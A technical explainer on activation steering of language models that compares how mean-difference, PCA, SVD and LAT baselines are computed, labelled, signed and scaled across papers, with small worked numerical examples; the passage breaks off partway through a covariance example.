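# PCA and SVD Baselines for Steering Language Models

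## Steering a language model by adding a vector to its activations

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or rewording the prompt. A language model generates text by predicting one small piece at a time. At each step it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that encode the text so far. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to these activations while the model runs. A suitable vector shifts the output towards a chosen concept or behaviour, such as a more cheerful tone, a refusal, or Chinese instead of English.

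Finding a suitable vector is the hard part. Some methods train one over many steps, or train an extra network. The methods that need the least computation only average activations the model has already produced, or apply standard linear algebra to them, as principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD) do. Researchers use these simple methods mainly as baselines, to check whether a more elaborate method improves results enough to justify its extra computation.

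### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes how they generate text. A tokenizer splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each an ID number, such as 1777 for "cat". The model looks up this number in a table to get a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from the preceding tokens, so the vector for "bank" depends on whether the words before it concern rivers or money. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

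An activation is the vector that a model holds for one token at one layer. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the model in Braun's experiments, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 entries. Each layer computes an update and adds it to a running sum called the residual stream, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe as a direct path from the input to the output. Anything added to this sum at one layer therefore remains in what all later layers receive. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, tried steering at four places within a layer and found that it tended to work best in the residual stream. They also found that performance rose towards the middle of the network, around layer 13, and then declined.

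### The steering operation

The operation itself is one addition:

h′ = h + αv

Steering replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with h′ = h + αv, and the rest of the model runs as usual. The steering vector v has as many entries as h. The number α sets the steering strength, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. Most implementations repeat the addition at every token the model generates. The altered activations feed into later layers and later tokens, so the intervention can change a whole continuation.

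Values of α from different papers are rarely comparable. Many researchers first scale v to length one, so that α alone sets the strength of the steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for inserting concepts into generated text, does this and then multiplies v by a factor and by the strongest response to the concept in its evaluation data. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) has no constant α and instead sets the size of the change to a fraction of the length of each token's activation.

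Whatever the convention, steering strength has a useful range, below which the output doesn't change and above which it gets worse. Wu and colleagues found that responses followed their instructions less well as strength increased, for every steering method they tried. Braun suggests that this happens because a large push can move activations into regions that the later layers were not trained on.

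### Contrast pairs and the mean difference

Most methods get v from contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in whether they show the target concept. In Braun's example, the concept is short-sightedness, and the prompt offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week, labelled A and B. The positive text ends with the letter for taking the money now, and the negative text with the letter for waiting. The researcher runs both texts through the model and records the activation at the last letter of each.

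The mean difference is the average positive activation minus the average negative one:

v = average(h⁺) − average(h⁻)

When the examples come in pairs, this equals the average of the differences h⁺ − h⁻ within each pair. Papers call it DiffMean, difference-in-means or contrastive activation addition (CAA). The invented example below has three pairs, and each activation has only three entries.

| Pair | Positive | Negative | Difference |
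|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 3, 1) | (4, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 4, 2) | (1, 2, 2) | (0, 2, 0) |
| 3 | (−3, 2, 0) | (−2, 0, 0) | (−1, 2, 0) |
| Average | (1, 3, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 2, 0) |

The mean difference is (0, 2, 0). The third entry varies from pair to pair, but both members of a pair share it, so it cancels. The first entry varies the most (it might track the topic of the text), but its differences average to zero. Only the second entry changes consistently with the concept. Steering the activation (2, 1, 1) with α = 1 gives (2, 3, 1), whose second entry is typical of the positive examples. Steering with α = 2 gives (2, 5, 1), whose second entry is larger than that of any example in the table.

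The same vector can be computed without strict pairs. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) defines it for two sets of prompts, one with the concept and one without, and Wu and colleagues likewise compare responses to different instructions. Pairing still helps to balance the texts in everything other than the concept. If the positive texts were mostly about sport and the negative ones mostly about cooking, the mean difference would point partly towards sport.

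### Concepts as directions

Adding the same vector to every activation makes sense only if strengthening a concept takes roughly the same change wherever the activation starts. This assumption is known as the linear representation hypothesis, in which models represent concepts as directions and the distance along a direction reflects how strongly the concept is present. The idea predates current language models. In word vectors from 2013, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", which suggested a single direction for gender.

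Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that a large share of papers assume the hypothesis to justify their methods without testing it. They distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Good counterexamples to the strong version include the circle in which GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week, and the spiral along which several models place the numbers in two-digit sums. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a concept that isn't a direction is not one of the features the hypothesis covers. Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating the claim for one concept, model, layer and dataset at a time.

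How one defines the concept can determine the outcome. The survey describes an experiment on a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear classifiers could tell black pieces from white ones in its activations with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but classifiers that distinguished "my" pieces from "your" pieces reached 99%. Even this accuracy shows only that the information is available in the activations. Steering also requires the model to use the direction when it produces its output.

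Braun considers the strong version almost certainly false for transformers, but thinks many concepts are close enough to directions for linear methods to be worth using. In the thesis's partial test of the hypothesis, on 36 multiple-choice datasets, steering was more reliable where the differences within pairs pointed in similar directions, as one would expect if the hypothesis held well for some behaviours and badly for others.

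A given set of examples may also fail to isolate a concept's direction, even when the concept has one. Models appear to store more concepts than their activations have dimensions, which is known as superposition, so the directions overlap. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a vector from a limited set of contrast examples may then pick up factors that happen to occur alongside the target.

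### SVD and PCA

SVD and PCA are alternatives to the mean difference for finding directions. Both start from a matrix X in which each row is one activation, or one difference between paired activations. With n rows and d columns, X describes n points in d-dimensional space.

SVD finds the line through the origin that passes closest to the points. More exactly, it finds the direction along which their squared distances from the origin add up to the largest total. It then finds the best direction at right angles to that one, and so on. In symbols,

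X = USVᵀ

The columns of V are the directions, called right singular vectors. S is a diagonal matrix of singular values, which rank the directions by how much of X each accounts for, and U records how much of each direction every row contains. The top right singular vector, the first column of V, is the usual candidate for a steering vector. It is also the leading eigenvector of XᵀX. (An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and the eigenvalue is the amount of stretching.)

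PCA subtracts the average row from every row before doing the same thing. Its line therefore passes through the centre of the cloud of points and not through the origin, and it follows the direction in which the points differ most from one another. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive this from the covariance matrix C, which records how the columns of X vary together. The variance of the data along a direction a of length one is aᵀCa, and the a that maximises it satisfies

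Ca = λa

The first principal component is the eigenvector of the covariance matrix C with the largest eigenvalue λ, and λ is the variance along it. Jolliffe and Cadima show that PCA is equivalent to an SVD of the centred matrix. They also complain that some fields use the name SVD only for the version without centring, as if the two were separate techniques.

Subtracting the average matters a great deal for steering. The three differences in the table are (1, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (−1, 2, 0). The squares of their second entries add up to 12 and those of their first entries to 2, so SVD returns (0, 1, 0), the direction of the concept. PCA first subtracts the average, (0, 2, 0), which removes what the pairs have in common and leaves (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). It then returns (1, 0, 0), which is perpendicular to the concept direction and describes only how the pairs differ from each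 other.

The general relation, writing m for the average row as a column vector, is

XᵀX = (n − 1)C + n mmᵀ

When the average is large compared with the spread, the last term dominates and the top singular vector lies close to m. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) describes this as a folk theorem and proves that SVD and PCA return exactly the same leading direction if the first principal component is parallel to the average. Otherwise they can disagree, as in the example.

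The vectors from SVD and PCA also differ from the mean difference in two practical ways. They have length one, so their length doesn't indicate how strongly to steer. Their sign is arbitrary, because (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0) describe the same line. One of these steers towards the concept and the other away from it, so the researcher needs a rule, usually based on the labels, to choose between them.

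### What the baselines compete with

The methods that need more compute differ mostly in what they train. A linear probe is a classifier trained to tell positive activations from negative ones, and its weights can serve as v. A trained steering vector is found by using gradient descent to adjust v until the steered model assigns a high probability to the desired responses. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For steering, one picks the dictionary entry that seems to match the concept. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on examples of the desired output. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources, trains only a small set of added weights. With prompting, the user asks the model for the concept in words.

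A baseline shows how much of a method's success comes from what is new in it. If an SAE with thousands of learned directions steers no better than the difference between two average activations, those directions have added nothing to the steering, even if they are useful for other purposes. The comparison is fair only if both methods are tuned with equal care. Im and Li steered at the same layer for every method and chose each method's strength from the same six values on separate validation data. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which compares ways of switching a model's output language, gives the added vectors the same length instead, because PCA and the mean difference can produce vectors of very different lengths.

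A comparison can also understate the more elaborate method if less effort goes into it. SAEs did poorly in Wu and colleagues' experiments, but Jørgensen and Hansen later used labelled Stack Exchange posts to help choose the dictionary entries and scored close to LoRA on the same benchmark.

The mean difference and PCA can give quite different steering results, though papers often group them together as simple baselines. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), for example, lists both, along with a probe, as "activation-space baselines" for its SAE method. On AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, the mean difference scored 0.239, SAEs scored 0.165, and PCA on the positive activations alone scored 0.105. A new method could therefore clearly beat PCA and still lose to the mean difference. In Im and Li's multiple-choice tests, the mean difference beat two kinds of PCA on all seven behaviours. For corrigibility,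 a willingness to accept correction, the steered model gave the target answer an average probability of 86% with the mean difference and 64% with either PCA vector. *LangFIR* (2026), which is about controlling the output language, names the mean difference as the strongest existing baseline on its benchmark.

But the ranking of these methods varies. *Steering the Language Axis* tested a small Qwen model on switching from English to Chinese. With added vectors of similar size, a PCA vector succeeded in 24.5% of cases and the mean difference in 11.2%. Differences in models and tasks may explain some of this disagreement, but some must come from the label "PCA", which these papers use for calculations on different matrices. In *LangFIR*, it refers to projecting the activations rather than adding a vector to them.

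## How the PCA and SVD baselines are computed and applied

Researchers compute all PCA and SVD steering vectors in the same way. They choose texts, a layer and token positions, record the activations, and arrange them (or differences between them) as the rows of a matrix. A standard function returns the top direction of this matrix. The researchers then choose its sign and a steering strength, and add the scaled vector to the activations while the model generates text. Versions of PCA differ mainly in which matrix they use.

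This example uses the three contrast pairs from the table above again. Their mean difference is (0, 2, 0). The second entry represents the concept, and the first varies most from text to text.

### Where the methods came from

Steering with averages is older than steering with principal components. Wu and colleagues trace it to 2016, when Larsen and colleagues used the difference between two average activations in an image model to change attributes of the generated pictures. The use of principal components came from work on a different problem, telling from a model's activations whether a statement is true.

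Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to answer yes-no questions without labelled answers. They wrote each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the last token of each version. The two versions differ in their final word and in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the word, they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation. Their main method then trained a small probe to give the two versions probabilities that add up to one. They also tried a simpler method, which took the first principal component of the differences between paired activations and sorted the questions by whether their projections onto it were positive or negative.

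Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the principal component method was 70.1% accurate, compared with 71.2% for the trained probe, 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers, and 83.7% for a classifier trained on the correct answers. This was the first comparison of a principal component with a trained method in this line of work, and training added about one percentage point. Burns and colleagues only classified statements and did not test steering.

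*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes this calculation as taking the top singular vector. Both descriptions are correct because subtracting each version's average makes the pair differences average to zero, and PCA and SVD find the same directions when the data has zero mean.

Subtracting the average removes whatever the pairs have in common. This worked because "Yes" was the true answer to only about half of the questions. The difference between true and false therefore pointed one way in about half of the pairs and the opposite way in the rest, so it nearly cancelled in the average and the subtraction left it mostly intact. In steering, however, the positive text always comes first, so the concept points the same way in every difference and the subtraction removes it.

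The method also depends on truth being the most prominent contrast left in the pairs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* warns that any other prominent difference can mislead it. For example, the experimenters in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) added an irrelevant word, "banana" or "shed", to the prompts. On one dataset, Chinchilla's activations then separated by true and false along the first component and by banana and shed along the second. If the word had been slightly more prominent, the order could have been reversed.

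In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a general method, named linear artificial tomography (LAT) by analogy with brain scanning. The three steps are to design texts that bring out the target, record the activations, and fit a linear model, usually PCA. The method differs for what they call concepts, such as truthfulness or emotion, and functions, such as lying or power-seeking.

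For a concept, a template asks the model to consider how much of it a given text contains, and breaks off just before the answer. PCA then runs on differences between the activations of two such texts. Zou and colleagues generally used no labels, and found that even texts written by the model itself could work. For a function, they gave a chat model the same instruction with two different prompts, one that requires the function and one that does not. They then flipped the sign of every second difference before running PCA, so that row i of the matrix is

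(−1)ⁱ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

The flip recreates the situation in Burns and colleagues' data, where the concept points one way in half of the rows and the opposite way in the other half. The average is therefore close to zero, and PCA has little to subtract. In the example, the rows become (1, 2, 0), (0, −2, 0) and (−1, 2, 0), and PCA returns the concept direction, (0, 1, 0). Without the flip, it returns (1, 0, 0), which is perpendicular to the concept direction.

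Zou and colleagues reported a gain of 18.1 percentage points over ordinary accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. That result helped make the approach popular, but it isn't a comparison of PCA with the mean difference. The paper presents several ways of reading and changing activations, including PCA as the baseline.

In the same year, Liu and colleagues proposed in-context vectors, which also use the principal direction of pair differences. The pairs come from demonstrations of a task, and the vectors are added at every layer of the model. In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) compared them on Llama 2-Chat 7B with function vectors, which come from the few attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that matter most for a task. In-context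 vectors were better at making toxic sentences polite and negative ones positive, while function vectors were better at precise tasks, such as producing an antonym or naming a country's capital. In-context vectors built from different demonstrations could also have very different effects, even with the same number of demonstrations and the same steering strength.

### Choosing texts, layers and tokens

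The texts determine which of the later calculations are possible. Im and Li use true pairs, in which the same question is followed by two different answers. Wu and colleagues instead use 72 positive and 72 negative examples for each AxBench concept, without pairing them. GPT-4o mini writes the positive responses to include the concept. The negative responses are the test model's ordinary answers to a separate sample of instructions, and all concepts share them to save money. A method that needs differences between paired examples therefore has to create its own pairs.

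Researchers usually fix the layer in advance or choose it on validation data. Wu and colleagues steer at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and at layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. To steer at several layers, researchers repeat the whole calculation for each one, because a direction in one layer may not mean the same thing in another. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compute their PCA vectors layer by layer in *VISPA*, a system that steers a model towards different human values and combines the resulting answers.

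The last choice before building the matrix is which tokens to record. Burns and colleagues' method uses one row per text, the activation at its last token. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* also uses one row per text, but averages the activations over all of the text's tokens. AxBench uses a separate row for every token of every text. This makes the matrix much larger, and PCA also picks up differences between tokens within a text. Averaging over tokens removes most of this variation before PCA.

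The number of rows also limits how many components PCA can find. After the average is subtracted, n rows can vary in at most n − 1 independent directions, so 72 texts with one row each yield at most 71 components, even if each activation has 4,096 entries.

### Building the matrix

The versions are easier to compare in one notation. Let m⁺ be the average positive activation, m⁻ the average negative activation, and m the average of all activations. For pair i, let dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ be the positive activation minus the negative one. The average of these differences, d̄, is the mean difference. Let top( ) be the top right singular vector of the matrix with the given rows. PCA subtracts the average row from each row, then applies top( ).

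Positive-only PCA, the version that AxBench calls PCA, ignores the negative texts:

v = top(hᵢ⁺ − m⁺)

PCA applied to texts that all show the concept returns the direction in which those texts differ most from each other. In the example, this direction is (0.98, 0.13, 0.13), which points almost entirely along the first coordinate.

Pooled PCA uses both classes, without telling the algorithm which row belongs to which:

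v = top(hᵢ − m)

The variance now includes the gap between the classes along with all other variation in the data, and the result in the example is (0.97, 0.18, 0.16). Wu and colleagues tested both versions on their benchmark and found no significant difference.

LAT, as Wu and colleagues run it, starts by shuffling all the activations and splitting them into random pairs. It divides each difference by its own length,

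δ = (hᵢ − hⱼ) / ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

and then applies PCA to these unit-length differences. This resembles the recipe for concepts in Zou and colleagues' paper more than the one for functions. If the two classes supply equally many rows, about half of the pairs contain one positive and one negative activation. The other half come from a single class and hold no information about the concept.

LAT is also close to pooled PCA. The difference between two randomly drawn activations has, on average, a covariance matrix of 2C, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. 2C has the same eigenvectors as C, so random-pair LAT would estimate the same direction as pooled PCA, from half as many rows, if it didn't divide each difference by its length. The division gives every pair equal weight, so a few outliers can't determine the result.

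The baseline called "RepE" in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* measures the positive activations from the negative average:

v = top(hᵢ⁺ − m⁻)

The average of these rows is the mean difference, and this method leaves it in. By the relation given earlier between SVD and PCA,

XᵀX = (n − 1)C⁺ + n d̄d̄ᵀ

where C⁺ is the covariance matrix of the positive activations. The first term alone would give positive-only PCA, and the second alone would give the mean difference. The result lies nearer to whichever term is larger. In the example, the variation among the texts is larger, and the vector is (0.97, 0.21, 0.14).

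### Center PCA and Diff PCA

Two further versions need real pairs. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) include both in EasySteer, an open-source program for steering language models. Diff PCA applies PCA to the pair differences:

v = top(dᵢ − d̄)

This is centred difference PCA, which gives (1, 0, 0) in the example. Center PCA first finds the midpoint of each pair,

mᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻) / 2

then subtracts it from both members and applies PCA to all the resulting vectors together.

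The name suggests that Center PCA is the version that removes the average difference, but it does the opposite. Subtracting the midpoint from the positive member leaves dᵢ/2, and subtracting it from the negative member leaves −dᵢ/2. The two add up to zero in every pair, so the whole matrix already has an average of zero, and PCA's own centring step changes nothing. The matrix to decompose is

Σ [ (dᵢ/2)(dᵢ/2)ᵀ + (−dᵢ/2)(−dᵢ/2)ᵀ ] = ½ Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ

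This is half the matrix that uncentred difference SVD decomposes, and the factor of one half does not change the directions. Center PCA and uncentred difference SVD therefore return the same vector, which is (0, 1, 0) in the example.

The PCA function in scikit-learn, the Python library Wu and colleagues used in their experiments, subtracts the average automatically. Anyone who passes it a matrix of pair differences therefore gets Diff PCA, even if they wanted the uncentred version. Adding the negative of every row to the matrix gives the uncentred version, because the average is then zero and subtracting it changes nothing.

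Xu and colleagues tested a PCA vector and the mean difference on TruthfulQA. On multiple-choice questions, PCA raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 50.6% to 62.7%, while the mean difference raised it to 56.8%. The mean difference was slightly ahead on the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 60.1% against 59.2%, and on open-ended questions for both models. The results table lists the PCA vector only as "PCA" and doesn't specify which of the program's two versions was used, although the two can be perpendicular to each other.

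### Which paper means which version

The table shows which calculation each label refers to. The third column gives the top direction for the three example pairs, with the sign chosen to make the largest entry positive.

| Version | Rows of the matrix | Result in the example | Label in the papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only PCA | hᵢ⁺ − m⁺ | (0.98, 0.13, 0.13) | "PCA" in Wu and colleagues; "PCA" in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, with several components |
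| Pooled PCA | hᵢ − m | (0.97, 0.18, 0.16) | "Top PC" in Im and Li |
| Random-pair LAT | unit-length differences of random pairs, centred | depends on the pairs drawn | "LAT" in Wu and colleagues |
| SVD of positives minus the negative average | hᵢ⁺ − m⁻ | (0.97, 0.21, 0.14) | "RepE" in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* |
| Centred difference PCA | dᵢ − d̄ | (1, 0, 0) | "RepE" in Im and Li; "Diff PCA" in Xu and colleagues; "CRC (TPC)" in Burns and colleagues |
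| Uncentred difference SVD | dᵢ | (0, 1, 0) | "Center PCA" in Xu and colleagues; nearly the same as "LAT" for functions in Zou and colleagues |

"RepE", short for representation engineering, is the most confusing of these labels. It refers to Zou and colleagues' paper, but neither of the two later papers that name a baseline "RepE" uses that paper's recipe for functions. Im and Li's formula has no alternating signs. They point out that their version would fail if every pair differed by exactly the same vector v*, because identical differences have no variance and so no first component. With alternating signs, the rows would be v* and −v*, and PCA would return the direction of v* exactly. Their poor results for "RepE" are therefore evidence about centred difference PCA, but only weak evidence about Zou and colleagues' method.

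Zheng and colleagues describe their PCA vector as the dominant axis that separates positive from negative examples. However, PCA finds the direction of greatest variance, which matches that axis only when the concept is the largest source of variance in the matrix.

### Using more than one component

A PCA baseline can use more than the first component. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* keeps the top k components in its "PCA" baseline and chooses k for each concept by cross-validation (repeatedly tuning on part of the data and testing on the rest). For agreeableness, one of the five personality traits tested, this selected 32 components for Llama and Gemma and 16 for Qwen.

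Steering adds one vector, so the k components have to be combined somehow. Adding them together makes little sense, because each has an arbitrary sign. A better way is to use them as a filter on a vector that already points from one class to the other. If the columns of V are the k components, then

v = VVᵀ(m⁺ − m⁻)

keeps the part of the mean difference that lies within their span and discards the rest. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* filters in this way for its own method, with a subspace chosen to suppress unwanted variation and with the average of all classes in place of m⁻.

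With k = 1, the vector points along the first component, whatever the mean difference is. As k grows, the filter discards less of the mean difference, and once the components span the whole space, the vector equals the mean difference. A filter with 32 components can behave much more like the mean difference than like one-component PCA. A good score for k-component "PCA" therefore doesn't contradict a bad score for the one-component version on AxBench.

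### Fixing the sign

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary because a and −a give the same variance, aᵀCa. Whether the software returns a or −a depends on details of the algorithm unrelated to the concept.

The usual remedy relies on the labels. Xu and colleagues project the positive and the negative activations onto v, average each group, and reverse v if the positive average is the lower one. The difference between the two averages is

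vᵀm⁺ − vᵀm⁻ = vᵀ(m⁺ − m⁻)

so their rule amounts to making v point within 90 degrees of the mean difference. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* states the same rule for its "RepE" baseline directly in terms of the mean difference.

Even positive-only PCA needs some negative examples to choose the sign of the direction. After centring, the projections of the positive activations average to zero along any direction, so they can't show which way the concept lies. PCA baselines for steering nearly always use at least this one bit of supervision, although papers often describe them as unsupervised.

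The rule works well when v has a clear component along the mean difference. When the two are almost perpendicular, the group averages along v are nearly equal and the sign is effectively random. Diff PCA in the example is the extreme case, because both groups average exactly 1 along (1, 0, 0) and the rule does not determine a sign. Such a vector would steer poorly with either sign. The problem is worse when steering at many layers, since each layer's sign must be set separately and vectors with opposite signs can partly cancel each other.

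Burns and colleagues had no labels, so in their evaluations they scored both ways of assigning "true" and "false" to the two sides of the direction and kept the better accuracy. They noted that one could in principle identify the sides without labels. Keeping the better accuracy is acceptable for showing that a direction exists, but someone who wants to use the direction still has to find out which side means "true".

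### Setting the strength

A principal component has length one by convention, so its length doesn't indicate how strongly to steer. The convention is needed because lengthening the vector a increases the variance aᵀCa without limit, so the maximisation has a solution only if the length is fixed. The eigenvalue λ doesn't indicate the steering strength either, because the variance along a direction can be large even if the two classes don't differ along it.

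The mean difference, by contrast, has a natural length. Adding it once moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one. Im and Li prove that no other fixed vector brings the negative activations closer to their positive partners, measured by average squared distance. The same criterion yields a strength for a principal component. For a unit vector v, the average of ‖dᵢ − αv‖² is smallest at

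α = vᵀ(m⁺ − m⁻)

In the example, the formula gives α = 2 for Center PCA, which reproduces the mean difference. It gives 0.27 for positive-only PCA and zero for Diff PCA, so by this criterion the Diff PCA vector should not be added at all. The formula also determines which sign to use, since a negative α means that v points the wrong way.

Researchers set the steering strength by trying several multiples of a reference length and keeping the one that produces the best text. The choice of reference length can favour one method over another.

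Im and Li use the simplest rule, trying the same six multipliers, from 0.5 to 3, for every method. But the vectors differ in length. The PCA vectors have length one, so their scaled length is at most 3, while the mean difference keeps its natural length and can be scaled to three times that. Unless the natural length happened to be close to one, the comparison tests the methods at different strengths.

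The scores give some reason to suspect that the PCA vectors were too weak. The two PCA versions decompose different matrices, yet the average probability of the target answer differs between them by less than half a percentage point on all seven behaviours. This could be because both vectors barely change the model's output, although it could also be because both versions found the same direction.

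In Wu and colleagues' rule, even the mean difference has length one, and the strength is

α = factor × largest projection

The largest projection is the highest value of vᵀh in the data Wu and colleagues use to test concept detection. They try 14 factors for each concept, choose the best on five instructions and report its score on five others. Scaling by the largest projection adapts the push to each direction, since a push of a given length is more unusual where activations hardly vary. It also tends to give PCA a bigger push than other methods at the same factor, because PCA selects directions along which activations vary widely. With 14 factors to choose from, the way the largest projection is computed may not matter much. When Wu and colleagues computed it differently for their sparse autoencoders, the average score changed only from 0.165 to 0.152, and most of the differences were not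 statistically significant.

Another possible reference is the average length of the activations at the chosen layer. It corrects for the fact that activations in some layers and models are much longer than in others, and it treats every direction alike. The per-token rule of *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* goes a step further:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

Here α runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for the mean difference and for the PCA and SVD baselines. At α = 1 the added vector is as long as the activation, so if the two are perpendicular, adding it turns the activation by 45 degrees.

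These rules can give the same token pushes of quite different lengths. Suppose one activation has length 40 and another has length 120. A fixed push of length 8 changes the first by 20% of its length and the second by about 7%. The per-token rule with α = 0.2 uses pushes of length 8 and 24, so both activations change by 20%.

Every rule for setting the steering strength still requires tuning. Brumley and colleagues found that the strength at which text began to degrade varied widely between tasks, and that weaker settings often had no noticeable effect. They could not identify a single strength that worked for every task. Zheng and colleagues follow Zou and colleagues in using a fixed coefficient for their PCA vectors, but their system's default method sets the strength separately for each input. A probe estimates how strongly the activations already express the target value, and the method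 adds only as much steering as needed.

### Adding the vector

Once the direction, sign and strength are set, most of these comparisons add the vector at only one layer. In-context vectors are added at all layers, and Brumley and colleagues found that they worked less well in every case when added at only one, two or four middle layers. Adding function vectors at several layers, by contrast, made them worse at precise tasks, though it sometimes helped with changes of tone. A result for single-layer PCA may therefore understate what the same directions can do when added at every layer, where many small changes accumulate.

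Adding the vector takes little computing time. Xu and colleagues measured the slowdown on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, serving many requests at once and steering all 28 layers. Steering reduced the model's speed by 12% for short texts, from 10,250 to about 8,990 tokens per second, and by 6.5% for longer texts. They used a vector of zeros, which keeps the length of the output unchanged. The speed would be the same for any fixed vector, whether it was computed with PCA, SVD or the mean difference.

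## Which versions recover the concept direction

In the three-pair example, Center PCA returned the concept direction and Diff PCA returned a direction perpendicular to it, although both used the same pairs. More generally, a simple statistical model gives a condition for each version to recover the concept direction. The condition depends on how large the concept's effect is compared with the other variation in the matrix.

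### A constant shift plus noise

Suppose that every pair difference is the same shift μ plus noise:

dᵢ = μ + εᵢ

The noise εᵢ has mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. It includes everything about the differences that varies from pair to pair, such as whether the positive answer is longer or more formal. The concept direction is the direction of μ. The mean difference estimates μ directly because the noise averages out.

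The model assumes that μ contains only the concept. If the positive texts also differ from the negative ones in topic, then μ includes the topic too, and any method that recovers μ recovers both. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* deliberately added such a difference in an experiment.

Uncentred difference SVD uses the differences as they are. With many pairs, its directions are the eigenvectors of the average of dᵢdᵢᵀ, which is

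E[(μ + ε)(μ + ε)ᵀ] = μμᵀ + Σ

The cross terms vanish because the noise averages to zero. The matrix μμᵀ has only one non-zero eigenvalue, ‖μ‖², and the corresponding eigenvector points along μ. A stronger concept therefore moves the top direction closer to μ.

Centred difference PCA first subtracts the average difference, μ. Only εᵢ remains, so the matrix is Σ alone. Doubling the concept's effect in every pair would not change this matrix.

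Pooled PCA uses the activations themselves. If m is the average of all activations and the classes are equally large, the positive average is m + μ/2 and the negative average is m − μ/2. The total covariance is the covariance within the classes, W, plus the covariance between their averages:

W + ½(μ/2)(μ/2)ᵀ + ½(−μ/2)(−μ/2)ᵀ = W + ¼μμᵀ

The concept is still in the matrix, but when the two classes are the same size it has a quarter of the weight it has in uncentred difference SVD. If a share q of the activations is positive, this relative weight is q(1 − q), which is largest at q = ½ and falls as the classes become more unequal.

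Without the division by length, random-pair LAT uses the matrix 2W + ½μμᵀ. This is twice the pooled matrix, so the method returns the same direction as pooled PCA.

If both classes have the same covariance, positive-only PCA uses W alone, and the "RepE" baseline in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses W + μμᵀ.

If the two texts in a pair vary independently, the noise matrices satisfy Σ = 2W. If the texts share a topic, the variation due to topic cancels in the difference and Σ is smaller. Good pairing therefore helps the versions that use differences within pairs, but not pooled or positive-only PCA.

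### A worked example

Suppose activations have two entries and μ = (3, 0), so the concept lies along the first axis. Let Σ = diag(1, 8), the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 8, and let both classes have covariance W = diag(0.5, 4). Since Σ = 2W, the pairing has cancelled no variance. All the matrices are diagonal, so each version returns the axis with the larger diagonal entry.

| Version | Matrix | Concept axis | Other axis | Axis returned |
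|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncentred difference SVD | μμᵀ + Σ | 10 | 8 | concept |
| SVD of positives minus the negative average | μμᵀ + W | 9.5 | 4 | concept |
| Centred difference PCA | Σ | 1 | 8 | other |
| Pooled PCA | W + ¼μμᵀ | 2.75 | 4 | other |
| Random-pair LAT, before normalising | 2W + ½μμᵀ | 5.5 | 8 | other |
| Positive-only PCA | W | 0.5 | 4 | other |

The mean difference is (3, 0), so it also lies on the concept axis. The versions that fail here would fail with any number of pairs, because the matrices are exact rather than estimated from a sample.

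In the example, uncentred difference SVD returns the concept axis when ‖μ‖² + 1 is greater than 8, so μ must be longer than about 2.6. Pooled PCA returns it when ¼‖μ‖² + 0.5 is greater than 4, so μ must be longer than about 3.7. Centred difference PCA and positive-only PCA have no such threshold, since lengthening μ doesn't affect them.

If the noise is normally distributed, dividing the random-pair differences by their lengths raises the concept axis's share of the total from 41% to about 45%. LAT still returns the other axis, but by a smaller margin.

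The success of uncentred difference SVD is partly due to the choice of numbers. In the example, the noise along the two axes is uncorrelated. If the two entries of the noise had a covariance of 2, the matrix would be

| | Concept | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 10 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 8 |

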